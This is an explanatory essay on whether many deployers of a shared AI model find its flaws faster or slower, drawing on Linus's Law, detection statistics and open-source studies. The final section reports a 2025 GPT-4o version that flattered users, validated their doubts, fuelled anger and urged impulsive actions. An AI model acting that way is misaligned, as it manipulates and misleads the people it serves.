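# Do many downstream deployers speed or slow the discovery of a flaw in a shared AI model?

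## One model in thousands of products, and two views of who finds its flaws

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes, summarises, translates or codes on request. Few companies train such models, and most businesses that want one depend on a company that does. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement, in which one firm trains a general model and others adapt it or build a product around it. The provider is the company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer is a company or person that builds the model into a product or an internal process. A bank's customer chat, a hospital's note-taker and a law firm's contract reader can all run on the same model with different instructions.

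A flaw in the model is then a flaw in every one of those products, and it isn't obvious whether this speeds or slows its discovery. Thousands of companies could run into the flaw, so perhaps one of them will find it within days. Or perhaps each company sees a few odd errors and blames its own setup, and nobody suspects the model for a long time.

### How a model reaches its users

The shortest route to users is the provider's own app, such as ChatGPT, where the provider is also the deployer. Other companies use an application programming interface (API), a service that takes text from their software and returns the model's answer. Cloud companies resell this access. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the company's Claude models as available through its own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Some providers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set by training,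 so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the provider. OpenAI's *Models* page lists more than ninety entries, including two models of this type, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

A model can also reach people through a chain of companies. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system for reporting AI flaws, that people use Claude through a website, through the API, and inside other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. People at the end of such a chain may not know exactly which model they are using. In a forum thread titled *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a developer building on the coding platform Replit had to ask the company whether its GPT-4o integration used a fixed version of the model or one that changed over time.

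The route determines who holds the records of requests and answers, and it can also change the answers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers and seven companies that host models for others. They found that Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. They also found that Together AI, a hosting company, states the numerical precision at which it runs gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision at which it runs the same weights. Two deployers can therefore get different behaviour from what both call the same model.

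### Snapshots, and why deployers are on different ones

Providers revise their models often, and a model's everyday name may cover several versions. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A deployer who keeps requesting the same snapshot is said to pin it. A deployer can instead request an alias, a name that the provider points to a different version from time to time. Google, for example, switches its "latest" alias with every new release of a given model variation and gives two weeks' notice by email. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese provider DeepSeek, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A deployer using it throughout would have changed models repeatedly without editing any code.

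Older Claude models have short aliases beside their dated names, but since the 4.6 generation a Claude name without a date has been a pinned snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the belief that these names are not pinned as a common misconception. Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing name. It releases an improved version under a new name, so deployers don't get a correction until they switch.

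How fast deployers switch to a new model version depends partly on a setting and partly on inertia. Microsoft lets its cloud customers choose between moving as soon as a new default version appears, moving when the current version expires, and not moving automatically, in which case the product stops working when the old version retires. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model, in 17,703 repositories. In 94% of the migrating applications, the model's name was in the source code itself and had to be edited by hand. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the provider had already shut the old model down. That figure probably overstates the delay among deployers as a whole, because Kim found these changes by searching for words like "deprecated" and "shutdown", which would miss many developers who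 upgraded early for a better model. Even so, it is good evidence that a sizeable group does not switch until the old model stops working.

Providers keep old versions running long after they release new ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5, by which time the company had released GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6 and begun on GPT-6. Resellers may retire models on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon listed it for another 143 days. The number of companies that use "GPT-5" or "Claude" is therefore an upper limit on the number that could observe any one flaw. If a flaw exists in only one snapshot, only deployers using that snapshot can see it, and a deployer who asks others about it may get honest denials from people running a different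 one. If the flaw persists across snapshots, more deployers could see it.

### Faults in the model and faults around it

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of some explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A model-wide flaw is a narrower category, an undesirable behaviour that comes from the model itself. Any deployer who sends similar text to the same snapshot of the model can expect the same failure at a similar rate. The flaw won't show in products that never send such text, so a weakness in reading contracts will not show in a recipe app.

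A fault in a deployer's prompt (the standing instructions that it sends with each request), data or code affects only that deployer, but it can look just like a fault in the model. One application in Kim's sample, which identified breeds, began to answer "Golden Retriever" every time. The provider had retired the model, so the application's requests were failing, and its code turned each failure into that answer.

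Some faults fall between the two. The provider or reseller runs the model inside a larger system, and Anthropic lists a request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the model's options) among the parts that can change while the weights stay the same. A fault in one of these parts affects every deployer on that route but no others. Fine-tuning, in which deployers continue the training on their own data, makes it even harder to tell where a fault came from. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, because one cannot easily work out from the finished model what each ingredient contributed.

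### Many eyes

The classic statement of the hopeful view of discovery is a 1997 essay about a different kind of software. In it, the programmer Eric Raymond described how volunteers across the internet had built Linux, a free operating system, by constantly releasing new versions and letting users find the faults. He called his explanation Linus's Law, after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

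Raymond (2002) argued in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, that more users find more bugs because each new user strains the program in a different way. Users also bring different tools and habits of mind, so a fault that baffles one may be plain to another. They hardly need to coordinate, since each has to talk only to the central developer. A later section extends the argument to the subtlest bugs. Each person who hunts for the cause of a symptom explores a partly random sample of the program's possible states, and for a complex bug a crowd searching in parallel will usually beat a few experts who try one path after another.

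Only part of this carries over to AI models. Linux users could read the program's source code, but a deployer who uses a model through an API sees only its outputs, and even downloadable weights are long lists of numbers, with no readable code to check for bugs. A post on John D. Cook's blog, *Shallow bugs versus reported bugs*, distinguishes the principle that many readers of the code will find and fix its bugs from a second principle, that if enough people use a program, somebody will run into each problem and report it or complain about it online. The second principle fits deployers well because it needs many users but no source code.

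The strongest argument that many deployers speed discovery is that no provider can test a model on everything its customers will do with it. Together, deployers try all of it, in trades and languages the provider's testers never thought of. They also have money at stake and someone to complain to. Because they share one snapshot, a deployer who isolates a failure can publish the text that triggers it, and the others can try it the same day. The mechanism is plausible, though Raymond's evidence for his law was mostly that Linux had not collapsed under its own complexity, which is weaker support than counts of real bugs and the dates people found them.

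### Isolated deployers

Raymond also made much of the opposing case. In his first version of the law, every problem would be transparent to somebody, but Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it. Raymond later added that users who cannot see the source code tend to report surface symptoms, leave out essential background and seldom say how to reproduce the fault. One error can also produce several symptoms that seem unrelated, depending on who is using the program and how. Deployers of a closed model are in the same position as those users. Torvalds thought that finding a problem was harder than understanding it, but he was talking about a program whose source code anyone could read.

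The pessimistic view adds that a deployer is worse placed than an ordinary software user to recognize a flaw. A deployer sees only its own traffic, so a small company may meet a rare failure a few times a year and have nothing to compare it with. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a firm in an AI supply chain typically knows its direct suppliers, sometimes its suppliers' suppliers, and generally not the rest of the network. The rest includes the model's other customers, whose experience would show whether the model is at fault.

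A strange output often has a cause other than a flaw in the model, and deployers may find those other explanations first. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic checker over 692 open-source projects that call language models, looking for nine poor practices, such as not pinning a version or not setting the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the output). The checker flagged at least one in 73.5% of the projects. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that few of the flags were mistaken and that the tool had missed more than a quarter of the real cases, so the true share may be higher. A poor practice need not cause any failure, but an engineer who sees a strange output and knows her own code is untidy has good reason to check the code first. If she changes something and the error does not come back for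 a month, she will believe she has fixed it. The provider's documentation may also give her an explanation that doesn't involve a flaw in the model. For example, Anthropic tells customers who notice unexpected behaviour on a previously stable model name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

Having more deployers may not even make them more willing to report a flaw. The blog post *Linus's Bystanders* suggests that people are less likely to deal with a bug when they know many others could, though this is a guess by analogy with experiments on whether bystanders help someone in distress.

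### Four steps from a failure to its recognition

After a flaw first has an effect, four things must happen before it is recognised. Somebody must see a wrong output and realise that it is wrong (noticing). Somebody must establish that the failure comes from the model and not from the deployer's prompt, data or code (attribution). The deployer must tell someone outside its organisation, usually the provider (reporting). Somebody must combine observations from many deployers for analysis (pooling).

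The many-eyes argument is mainly about noticing. It gives good reason to think that, with thousands of deployers, someone will soon notice when an output is wrong. The isolation argument is mainly about attribution and the steps that follow it, so someone who holds it can accept everything Raymond claimed about noticing. Both arguments can be right about the same flaw, because a hundred people might notice wrong outputs in the first week and nobody might trace them to the shared model for a year.

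These steps can come in a different order, and the order matters. A glaring failure can go from a screenshot to general recognition in an afternoon, with little attribution in between, because readers try it for themselves. A rare, ordinary-looking error can go unreported because the deployer waits until she is fairly sure the model is to blame, and she cannot be fairly sure without other deployers' reports. Someone who already holds many deployers' records can avoid this problem by pooling them first.

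In an invented example, a model snapshot that summarises contracts drops the word "not" in one summary out of two thousand, so a summary might say that a tenant may sublet when the lease forbids it. A property firm that runs forty leases a week through the model will meet the error about once a year. A clerk may notice it if she happens to check that summary against the lease. To find the cause, she runs the lease again, gets a correct summary, and concludes that the scan was poor or that the prompt asked for too much brevity. She adds an instruction to keep all negatives and sees nothing to report. If she did write to the provider, she could send only one bad summary that she could not reproduce. Yet if three thousand firms of that size use the same snapshot, about sixty summaries a week lose a "not", and a person who saw all sixty together would probably notice the pattern quickly. Pooling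 the summaries would make that possible, but they are spread across some sixty firms, most of which have not noticed anything.

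## How the time to notice a flaw depends on the number of observers

The number of deployers alone is a poor guide to how quickly a flaw is noticed, as the sixty contract summaries that lose a "not" each week show. The time also depends on how much one failure reveals. A person can recognise a conspicuous flaw from a single instance, such as a shop's chat assistant insulting a customer. A statistical flaw shows only as a raised rate of ordinary-looking errors, as when a model that has always misread a few invoice totals starts to misread more of them. Extra observers speed the discovery of both, but for a statistical flaw they help only if someone combines their observations. The numbers below are round, illustrative figures, not measurements of any real model.

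### When one failure is enough

Suppose that N deployers use the same snapshot and that each handles m interactions a day. The flaw appears in a fraction p of interactions, and each person who sees it reports it with probability r. On average the flaw then causes N × m × p failures a day and N × m × p × r reports. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the mean time to the first report is

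T = 1 / (N × m × p × r)

If 1,000 deployers each handle 10,000 interactions a day, and a flaw appears once in a million interactions, there will be about ten failures a day across all the deployers. If 5% of failures are reported, because most people who get a bad answer tell nobody who could act on it, the mean wait for a report is 2 days. A single deployer with 10,000 interactions a day would have one failure every 100 days on average, and the mean wait would be 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. OpenAI planned to run the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 for only sixteen months.

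The four quantities in the formula are interchangeable, so persuading twice as many people to report shortens the time to notice a flaw exactly as much as doubling the number of deployers. The benefit of adding deployers shrinks quickly. Going from one deployer to ten cuts the time by 1,800 days, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it by less than two days.

Detection time runs from a flaw's release until someone establishes that its failures share a cause, so it continues past the first report if nobody takes that report seriously. The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. The mean wait for eight reports is eight times the mean wait for one. If people recognized a flaw only at the eighth report, the thousand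 deployers would need 16 days on average, and the single deployer would need more than forty years.

The first report of a common flaw comes almost at once. The faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025, for instance, affected far more than one request in a million. If p were one in a thousand, the same deployers would send 500 reports a day, and the first would arrive after about three minutes. Any long delay in recognising such a flaw must come from a later step.

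### When only the rate has changed

A deployer whose invoice reader has always been wrong 2% of the time learns almost nothing from one more mistake. She has to review a sample of outputs, count the errors, and ask whether the count is too high to be bad luck. The base rate, p₀, is how often this kind of error occurs when the flaw is absent, and p₁ is the raised rate. The number of outputs she must review is approximately

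n = [ ( a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here a depends on how often she is willing to raise a false alarm, and b on how sure she wants to be of catching a real rise. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a is 3.09. For a 90% chance of catching the rise (90% power), b is 1.28.

A deployer needs to review about 4,200 outputs to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. She expects about 85 errors in that sample if nothing has changed and about 127 if the flaw is present, and she should raise the alarm at about 113. At 200 reviews a day, this takes 21 days. If 1,000 such deployers pool their reviews, they have 200,000 a day and reach the same total in about half an hour.

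The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the rise, so small rises are very expensive to see alone.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Outputs to review | One deployer, 200 a day | 1,000 deployers, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,200 | 6 days | 8 minutes |
| 3% | 4,200 | 21 days | half an hour |
| 2.5% | 16,000 | 80 days | 2 hours |
| 2.1% | 380,000 | 5 years | 2 days |

In this formula, n counts only the outputs that someone compares with the original, even if a deployer handles a million invoices a day. The property firm with forty leases a week would need two years to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, even if its clerk checked every summary.

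The calculation also underestimates how long the deployer needs, because it assumes that she already knows her base rate. If she has to estimate it from a sample taken before the change, she needs about 9,300 outputs from before and 9,300 from after, which would take three months to review, and she would have to begin before the flaw arrived. If the flaw was already in the model when she launched her product, she has no earlier period to compare with, and the raised rate will look like the model's normal performance. Pooling doesn't solve this, because every deployer who started on the same snapshot also lacks an earlier period. They would need a comparison with another model or with human work.

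### More observers, more false alarms

If 1,000 deployers each run this test on a sound model with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%, an average of one will raise a false alarm, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Few deployers run formal tests, and people who rely on impressions will be wrong more often.

Suppose each of the 1,000 deployers has a 5% chance of complaining to the provider in any month when the model is working normally. The provider can then expect 50 complaints a month, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a flaw doubles each deployer's chance of complaining, the expected total rises to 100. That increase is about 7 standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce, and one person counting complaints would easily notice it.

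Without a tally, the same 100 complaints look unremarkable. Half would have come in without the flaw, and the other half look no different. If fifty support engineers share the work, each goes from about one such complaint a month to about two. A single complaint is also weak evidence. It is twice as likely if the flaw exists, so an engineer who thought there was a 10% chance of a flaw should now think there is an 18% chance. At 18%, it is reasonable to tell the customer to check her prompt, so the provider can miss the flaw even if all fifty engineers respond reasonably.

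The tally's power depends on how many deployers contribute. With 100 deployers, a flaw would raise the expected monthly total from 5 complaints to 10, but a sound model would also produce 10 or more in about one month in 35. A total of 10 might therefore justify a second look, but not much more.

These figures assume that deployers complain independently, but one complaint often prompts others. When a developer posts that the model has got worse this week, others may start to notice errors they would have ignored, and complain too. If the 1,000 deployers fall into groups of ten that always complain together, their complaints are only as informative as those of 100 independent deployers, and a doubling in complaints shrinks from 7 standard deviations to about 2.3. A much weaker link has a similar effect. If any two deployers' decisions to complain have a correlation of just 1%, the standard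 deviation of the total grows from 7 to about 23. Adding deployers then barely helps, because the variation they share grows along with the total. At that correlation, a doubling never exceeds 2.3 standard deviations, even with a million deployers.

Some copied reports are useful. A deployer who reads a post about a failure, runs the same input and gets the same failure adds evidence, even though she would never have looked without the post. Copied reports do harm when they raise the count without adding a new observation. A provider that sees only the monthly total of reports cannot tell the two kinds apart.

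### What variety adds, and what it leaves out

The formula for a conspicuous flaw uses one average rate p for all deployers, but real flaws usually affect some deployers more than others. The model might mishandle drug doses written in an old unit that only one deployer in a thousand sends it. Whether anyone encounters this flaw depends on how varied the deployers are. With 100 deployers drawn at random, the chance that at least one sends such text is 10%. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 deployers and above 99% with 5,000.

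Raymond's point that each new user strains a program differently also applies to deployers of a shared AI model, and Anderson adds that a large group of testers is more likely to resemble the eventual users. A thousand deployers who all run similar customer-service assistants would be much less useful for finding flaws than you would expect from their combined traffic.

When deployers vary, though, one that meets a flaw may have nobody else to confirm it. With 1,000 deployers in the drug-dose example, the chance that two or more of them send such text is only 26%, so a deployer that meets the flaw is more likely than not to be the only one. Its reports may still arrive as fast as before. If the flaw spoils one in a thousand of its 10,000 daily interactions, it sees ten failures a day, and at a 5% reporting rate the provider hears of one every two days, just as when the flaw was spread thinly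 across everyone. But the first eight reports now come from one company, which suggests a fault in that company's code, whereas reports from eight companies would suggest a fault in the model.

When a statistical flaw affects deployers unevenly, pooling their data without separating it by product can make the flaw slower to detect than not pooling at all. Suppose the flaw raises one deployer's error rate from 2% to 30% and leaves the other 999 unaffected. That deployer can detect it within a few dozen reviewed outputs. The pooled error rate rises only from 2% to 2.028%, and the thousand deployers would need about 24 days of reviewing to detect that. Whoever pools the data therefore needs to know which product each error came from and what the product does, and must analyze subsets separately, though each additional subset raises the chance of a false alarm.

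Evidence from AI coding tools suggests that many failures are this scattered. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, studied 5,001 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. They had another AI model identify concrete failures among 1,033 sessions with low success scores, then automatically grouped similar failures into 538 types, an average of fewer than two failed sessions per type. The grouping may have split some failures that a programmer would call the same, which would exaggerate the number of types.

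Li and colleagues asked how long a developer must test before the next session is unlikely to reveal a new type of failure. They drew sessions at random from the collection and calculated an upper limit on that probability that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On average, it took about 3,045 sessions before they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10%. All these sessions involved one kind of work, and there are surely more types of failure in the world than in a fixed collection, so a model with every sort of customer would probably need many more sessions. Their method can allow for testers whose tasks differ from those of later users, but only if the developer knows how the tasks differ.

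### Does testing effort add up?

The many-eyes view treats the experience of many separate users as one large test. Engineers model such testing with reliability-growth models, which describe how software becomes more dependable as people test it and remove the bugs they find. Anderson first used these models in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) to ask whether publishing a program's source code helps its attackers more than its defenders.

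The model starts with a program that has many bugs. Bug number i makes a randomly chosen test fail with probability Eᵢ. After t tests, the chance that nobody has yet hit that bug is e^(−Eᵢt), so on average it still contributes Eᵢ × e^(−Eᵢt) to the chance that the next test fails. Summed over all the bugs, the chance of failure on the next test is approximately

E ≈ K / t

where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. The reason is that testers soon find the common bugs, while the very rare ones hardly ever matter. At any moment most of the remaining trouble comes from bugs that appear about once in t tests, and a little calculus shows that no single bug can contribute more than about 0.37/t. Put in terms of time, a program that is to run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least about 100,000 hours of testing.

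In this model, it doesn't matter who does the testing. The thousand deployers run ten million tests a day, and ten times as many would reach any given reliability in a tenth of the time. Anderson also allows for outsiders who cannot see the source code. If that makes bugs λ times harder for them to find, an hour of an outsider's testing counts for 1/λ of an insider's. Even with λ as high as 100, he argues, tens of thousands of outside testers will soon contribute more than a few dozen insiders. This is encouraging for deployers, who also can't usefully inspect a model's internals.

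A low reporting rate works much like a large λ. If only 5% of sightings reach somebody who can act, ten million interactions produce as many useful reports as half a million would with full reporting. In Anderson's argument, λ cancels out because attackers searching for the same bugs face the same difficulty. The reporting rate doesn't cancel out for customers of a flawed product, since they run into the failure whether or not earlier customers reported it.

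According to Anderson, the K/t result requires that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent of each other, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. The last condition fits language models badly, since a deployer on a pinned snapshot gets no fix until she switches to a new one, which may have new flaws. Anderson notes that in ordinary software the newest code will dominate overall reliability, and a newly trained model is closer to being new throughout. On that view, each release resets t most of the way to zero, although some of the earlier testing would still be useful for flaws that persist from one version to the next.

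The condition of random discovery fails too, and Anderson roughly checks how much that matters. In the early 2000s Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as GNU/Linux, so if users' testing effort added up, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. But each had about fifty reported security vulnerabilities a year, and Anderson thought it plain that Windows had no such advantage. He suggests that Linux may have started with better code, and that its users may have been more willing and able to report problems, whereas Windows users would just restart the machine. This is one comparison with several possible explanations, and reported vulnerabilities are a loose measure of reliability, but it counts against using the number of users as a stand-in for the amount of effective testing.

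Anderson also mentions an economic reason why effort may fall short. The economist Hal Varian analysed cases in which everyone's protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Each participant then does less than would be best for the group, because the others get most of the benefit. Total reliability still improves as more participants join, so this is a weaker worry than the possibility that a crowd of bystanders would do less than one person.

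Even if the observers' effort adds up perfectly, they can still miss most of the flaws when a system has many rare ones. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, so the system fails about every thousand hours. A million hours of testing would find about a thousand of the bugs, or 0.1%, and the next failure would almost certainly come from one the testers had not found. If a shared model had flaws like these, its many deployers would constantly report failures, but hardly any two would come from the same flaw.

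### When observers send only a yes or a no

The pooling described so far requires deployers to hand over reviewed outputs, which may contain customers' contracts or medical notes. They might only be willing to send much less information. Engineers working on radar and other sensors faced a similar problem, since sending all the raw data to one place was expensive. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended the standard theory of statistical testing to sensors in different places, and the resulting field is called decentralised detection.

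In the basic model, each of N observers makes an observation and sends a short message, perhaps a single yes or no, to a fusion centre, which decides whether the flaw exists. John Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* shows that even with yes-or-no messages, the centre's chance of error falls exponentially as N grows. If the observations are independent and of the same kind, almost nothing is lost when many observers all apply the same threshold, and the paper cites calculations in which this works very well with as few as ten. More generally, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) concludes that if observers process their data well, the loss compared with sending all of it can be small.

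In the invoice example, each deployer reviews 200 outputs a day and expects 4 errors without the flaw (a 2% rate) and 6 with it (3%). If deployers share their error counts, 21 or 22 of them are enough for the 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% power used above. If each instead reports only whether it found six or more errors, it answers yes 21% of the time without the flaw and 56% of the time with it. By the same formula, which is only approximate at such small numbers, about 31 deployers are then enough, nine or ten more than when they share counts.

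The threshold has to be low, however, and a deployer who says yes 21% of the time when nothing is wrong would be a nuisance to any support desk. Tsitsiklis warns that the best messages for the centre may be very poor verdicts on their own. Real deployers tend to wait until they are fairly sure. If each one kept to a 0.1% false-alarm rate with its 200 outputs, it would need to see twelve errors before reporting a flaw, which would happen less than 2% of the time even when the flaw was present. The centre would then need about 360 deployers instead of 31, because waiting for a solid case discards most of the information the group has.

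The centre can also weigh answers by how reliable their senders are. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* notes that Tenney and Sandell did not work out how the centre should combine the messages, and that Chair and Varshney later did. By Bayes' rule, a complaint from a deployer who complains 5% of the time when there is no flaw and 10% of the time when there is one doubles the odds that the flaw exists. A yes from a deployer who has run the full 4,200-output test multiplies the odds by 900, about as much as ten of those complaints together.

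Who reports to whom matters a great deal. A chain, in which each observer combines its own observation with a yes or no from the one before and passes on a new yes or no, does far worse than direct reports when there are many observers. Tsitsiklis shows that if the evidence from any single observation is limited, the chance of a wrong answer at the end of the chain never falls below some fixed level above zero, however many observers there are. Complaints that pass from an app's users to its maker, then to a reseller and then to the provider form a similar chain, but such chains are short, and a chain of two need not do worse than direct reports. *Decentralized detection in sensor network architectures with feedback* proves that when observers send their yes or no to a centre, letting some of them also broadcast it to the rest does not make the centre's error fall any faster in the limit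 of many observers.

These results are harder to apply to deployers than to radar. The good results depend on independent observations, and Viswanathan and Varshney report that without independence the best strategy is in general intractable to compute. The theory also assumes that every observer answers, but a provider hears only from deployers who think they have found a flaw. A deployer who reports nothing may have found nothing or may never have looked, so the provider doesn't know how many reports to expect from a sound model.

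The centre also has to know which flaws to ask about. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, proved that in the limit of many observers, one shared rule is enough for two hypotheses, but M hypotheses may need up to M(M − 1)/2 different rules, which is 3 for three hypotheses and 45 for ten. In his example with three hypotheses, each possible yes-or-no question tests for one of them and does not distinguish between the other two, so the best plan is to give each question to a third of the observers. A provider could similarly ask some deployers whether summaries are losing negatives and others whether totals are wrong, but it could not ask about a flaw that nobody had imagined.

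## What is known of how fast many users find flaws

Open-source projects keep public records of every change to their code and of many flaws people later found in it, so researchers could check Raymond's claim about many eyes. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, only a few accounts by providers of their own mistakes and an occasional test by an outsider. Most of the software studies go against his claim, but they count people who write or review code, and a deployer is more like an ordinary user who runs into a failure.

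### Counting the people who write and review code

If many eyes make code safer, files that more developers have worked on should have fewer vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. In 2009 Meneely and Williams tested this on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used the project's change logs to count how many developers had worked on each file before release, then checked which files later needed a fix for a vulnerability. In *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software* (2010), they repeated the analysis on the programming language PHP and on Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, and added 18 months of newly discovered Linux vulnerabilities.

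Meneely found in his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, that vulnerable files in Linux, PHP and Wireshark had more developers than other files. Developers changed 10,454 Linux files in the 16 months before release, and 284 of those files later proved vulnerable. The vulnerable files had 5.0 developers on average and the others 2.2. The figures were 6 and 1 for PHP, and 6 and 3 for Wireshark. Of the Linux files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, against 2.9% of the rest. This last comparison covers only about 60 heavily shared files, of which about 27 were vulnerable, or 9.5% of all the vulnerable Linux files.

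The correlation doesn't show that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. The vulnerable Linux files had been changed an average of 14.2 times, against 4.0 for the others, and each change can add a mistake. Code at the centre of a system probably attracts both developers and mistakes. Meneely could also count only the vulnerabilities found by February 2010. If busy files get more scrutiny after release, a larger share of their vulnerabilities will be found, which could explain some of the correlation and would be consistent with Linus's Law. But the vulnerabilities were in the files when Red Hat released them, so the many developers who had worked on the busiest files had not removed those vulnerabilities beforehand.

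Another of Meneely's measures is closer to the situation of isolated deployers. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if two or more groups of developers had worked on them but otherwise had little to do with each other. He took this as a reason to create more contact between such groups.

A reviewer, who reads a proposed change before it goes into the program, is a better match for Raymond's eyeballs than someone who writes code. In *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (2014), Meneely and seven colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had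 taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

The first Chromium result may arise because projects send their riskiest changes to more reviewers. The second is more useful here because it suggests that a few people who can recognise a vulnerability help more than a larger number who can't. Deployers also vary in expertise. A law firm is well placed to notice when a model misstates a contract, but may have nobody who would recognise insecure code.

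Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019) used a different measure of flaws in *Linus's Law: More Eyes Fewer Flaws in Open Source Projects*. They ran static analysis tools, which look for faulty patterns in code without running it, on seven popular Java projects from GitHub and found that files with more developers tended to have more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, they used the number of forks (copies that people make to work on the code themselves) as a stand-in for the number of developers and found no correlation with flaws. They concluded that they had no evidence for the law. Their method has an advantage over Meneely's because a tool applies the same rules to a neglected file as to a busy one. However, it reports only the kinds of flaws it looks for, and users may never notice many of those.

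Unlike these studies, Datta, Sarkar and colleagues (2014) measured time in *How many eyeballs does a bug need?*, using 1,016 Android bugs and the 73 developers responsible for them. They linked two developers if they were responsible for similar bugs. Developers with more links closed their bugs faster, by about 3.3 days for each extra link, when the average was 69 days. Developers who acted as go-betweens for others in the network took longer. The model explained only 17% of the variation between developers, and the go-between effect is less than two standard errors from zero. The researchers also left out every bug that took more than a year to close. They measured time from when someone opened a report, so their result shows how quickly a team closes a known bug, not how long the bug went unnoticed.

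Meneely points out that Linus's Law covers users and testers as well as developers, and that he studied only developers. The Chromium and GitHub studies have the same limit. Developers can introduce flaws into the files they change, but deployers who call a model through an API cannot add flaws to the model, so the danger that more contributors will introduce more flaws doesn't carry over. The studies do undermine the assumption that many people involved with a piece of software will find its flaws without special skill or effort.

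### Users who run into the problem

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, reported in daniel.haxx.se's *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* that the project had recorded 30 vulnerabilities in 16 years. On average, each had been in the code for 2,100 days by the time it was fixed, which is more than five and a half years, or about 30 releases. The maintainer thought every one of them was fairly obvious once somebody had pointed it out.

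The curl project published information about a flaw an average of 19 days after receiving the report, so nearly all of the 2,100 days passed before anyone reported anything. The 2,100-day average covers only the flaws that people had found, and any that were still hidden would have lasted longer. People mostly found the flaws while looking for the cause of a problem they had run into, rather than by reading the code. This fits the second principle on John D. Cook's blog, that somebody among many users will hit each problem, though this can take years. A security hole causes most users no trouble until an attacker exploits it, so only a small fraction of curl's users were ever in a position to notice one.

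Half of the reports came in the last two years of the period, and the project received twice as many in 2014 as in 2013. The maintainer did not know whether more people were reading the code, users were paying more attention to problems, or users had become better at recognizing which problems affected security. A large number of users does not guarantee any of these. According to curl's *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow*, few users of any project read its code, and people often choose a program because others use it, assuming someone has already checked it. Companies may choose an AI model for the same reason.

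*The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020), which measures the share of a project's changes that are bug fixes, gives the many-eyes view some support. Within the same organisation, such as Google or Facebook, the most popular projects had a higher share of fixes than the less popular ones. The paper attributes this to large communities finding bugs more efficiently, but a higher share could also mean that there were more bugs to fix. The popular projects also had an average of 219 authors, 144% more than the others, so the effect may come from contributors rather than users.

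*Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) is better evidence about the effect of use. Most people run only some of Linux's many optional parts. The paper compared fault rates in the files of a broad standard build, which includes what ordinary users run, with those in the rest of the kernel. In most cases, the standard build had the lower rate. The study's explanation is that many users encounter any fault in code that runs often, and some fix it or ask a maintainer to. Developers may also write commonly used code more carefully, which would produce the same pattern.

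### A flattering model, withdrawn after a weekend

A flaw in an AI model can come to light within days of the model's release. In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which the company began releasing on Thursday 24 April and finished releasing on Friday. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

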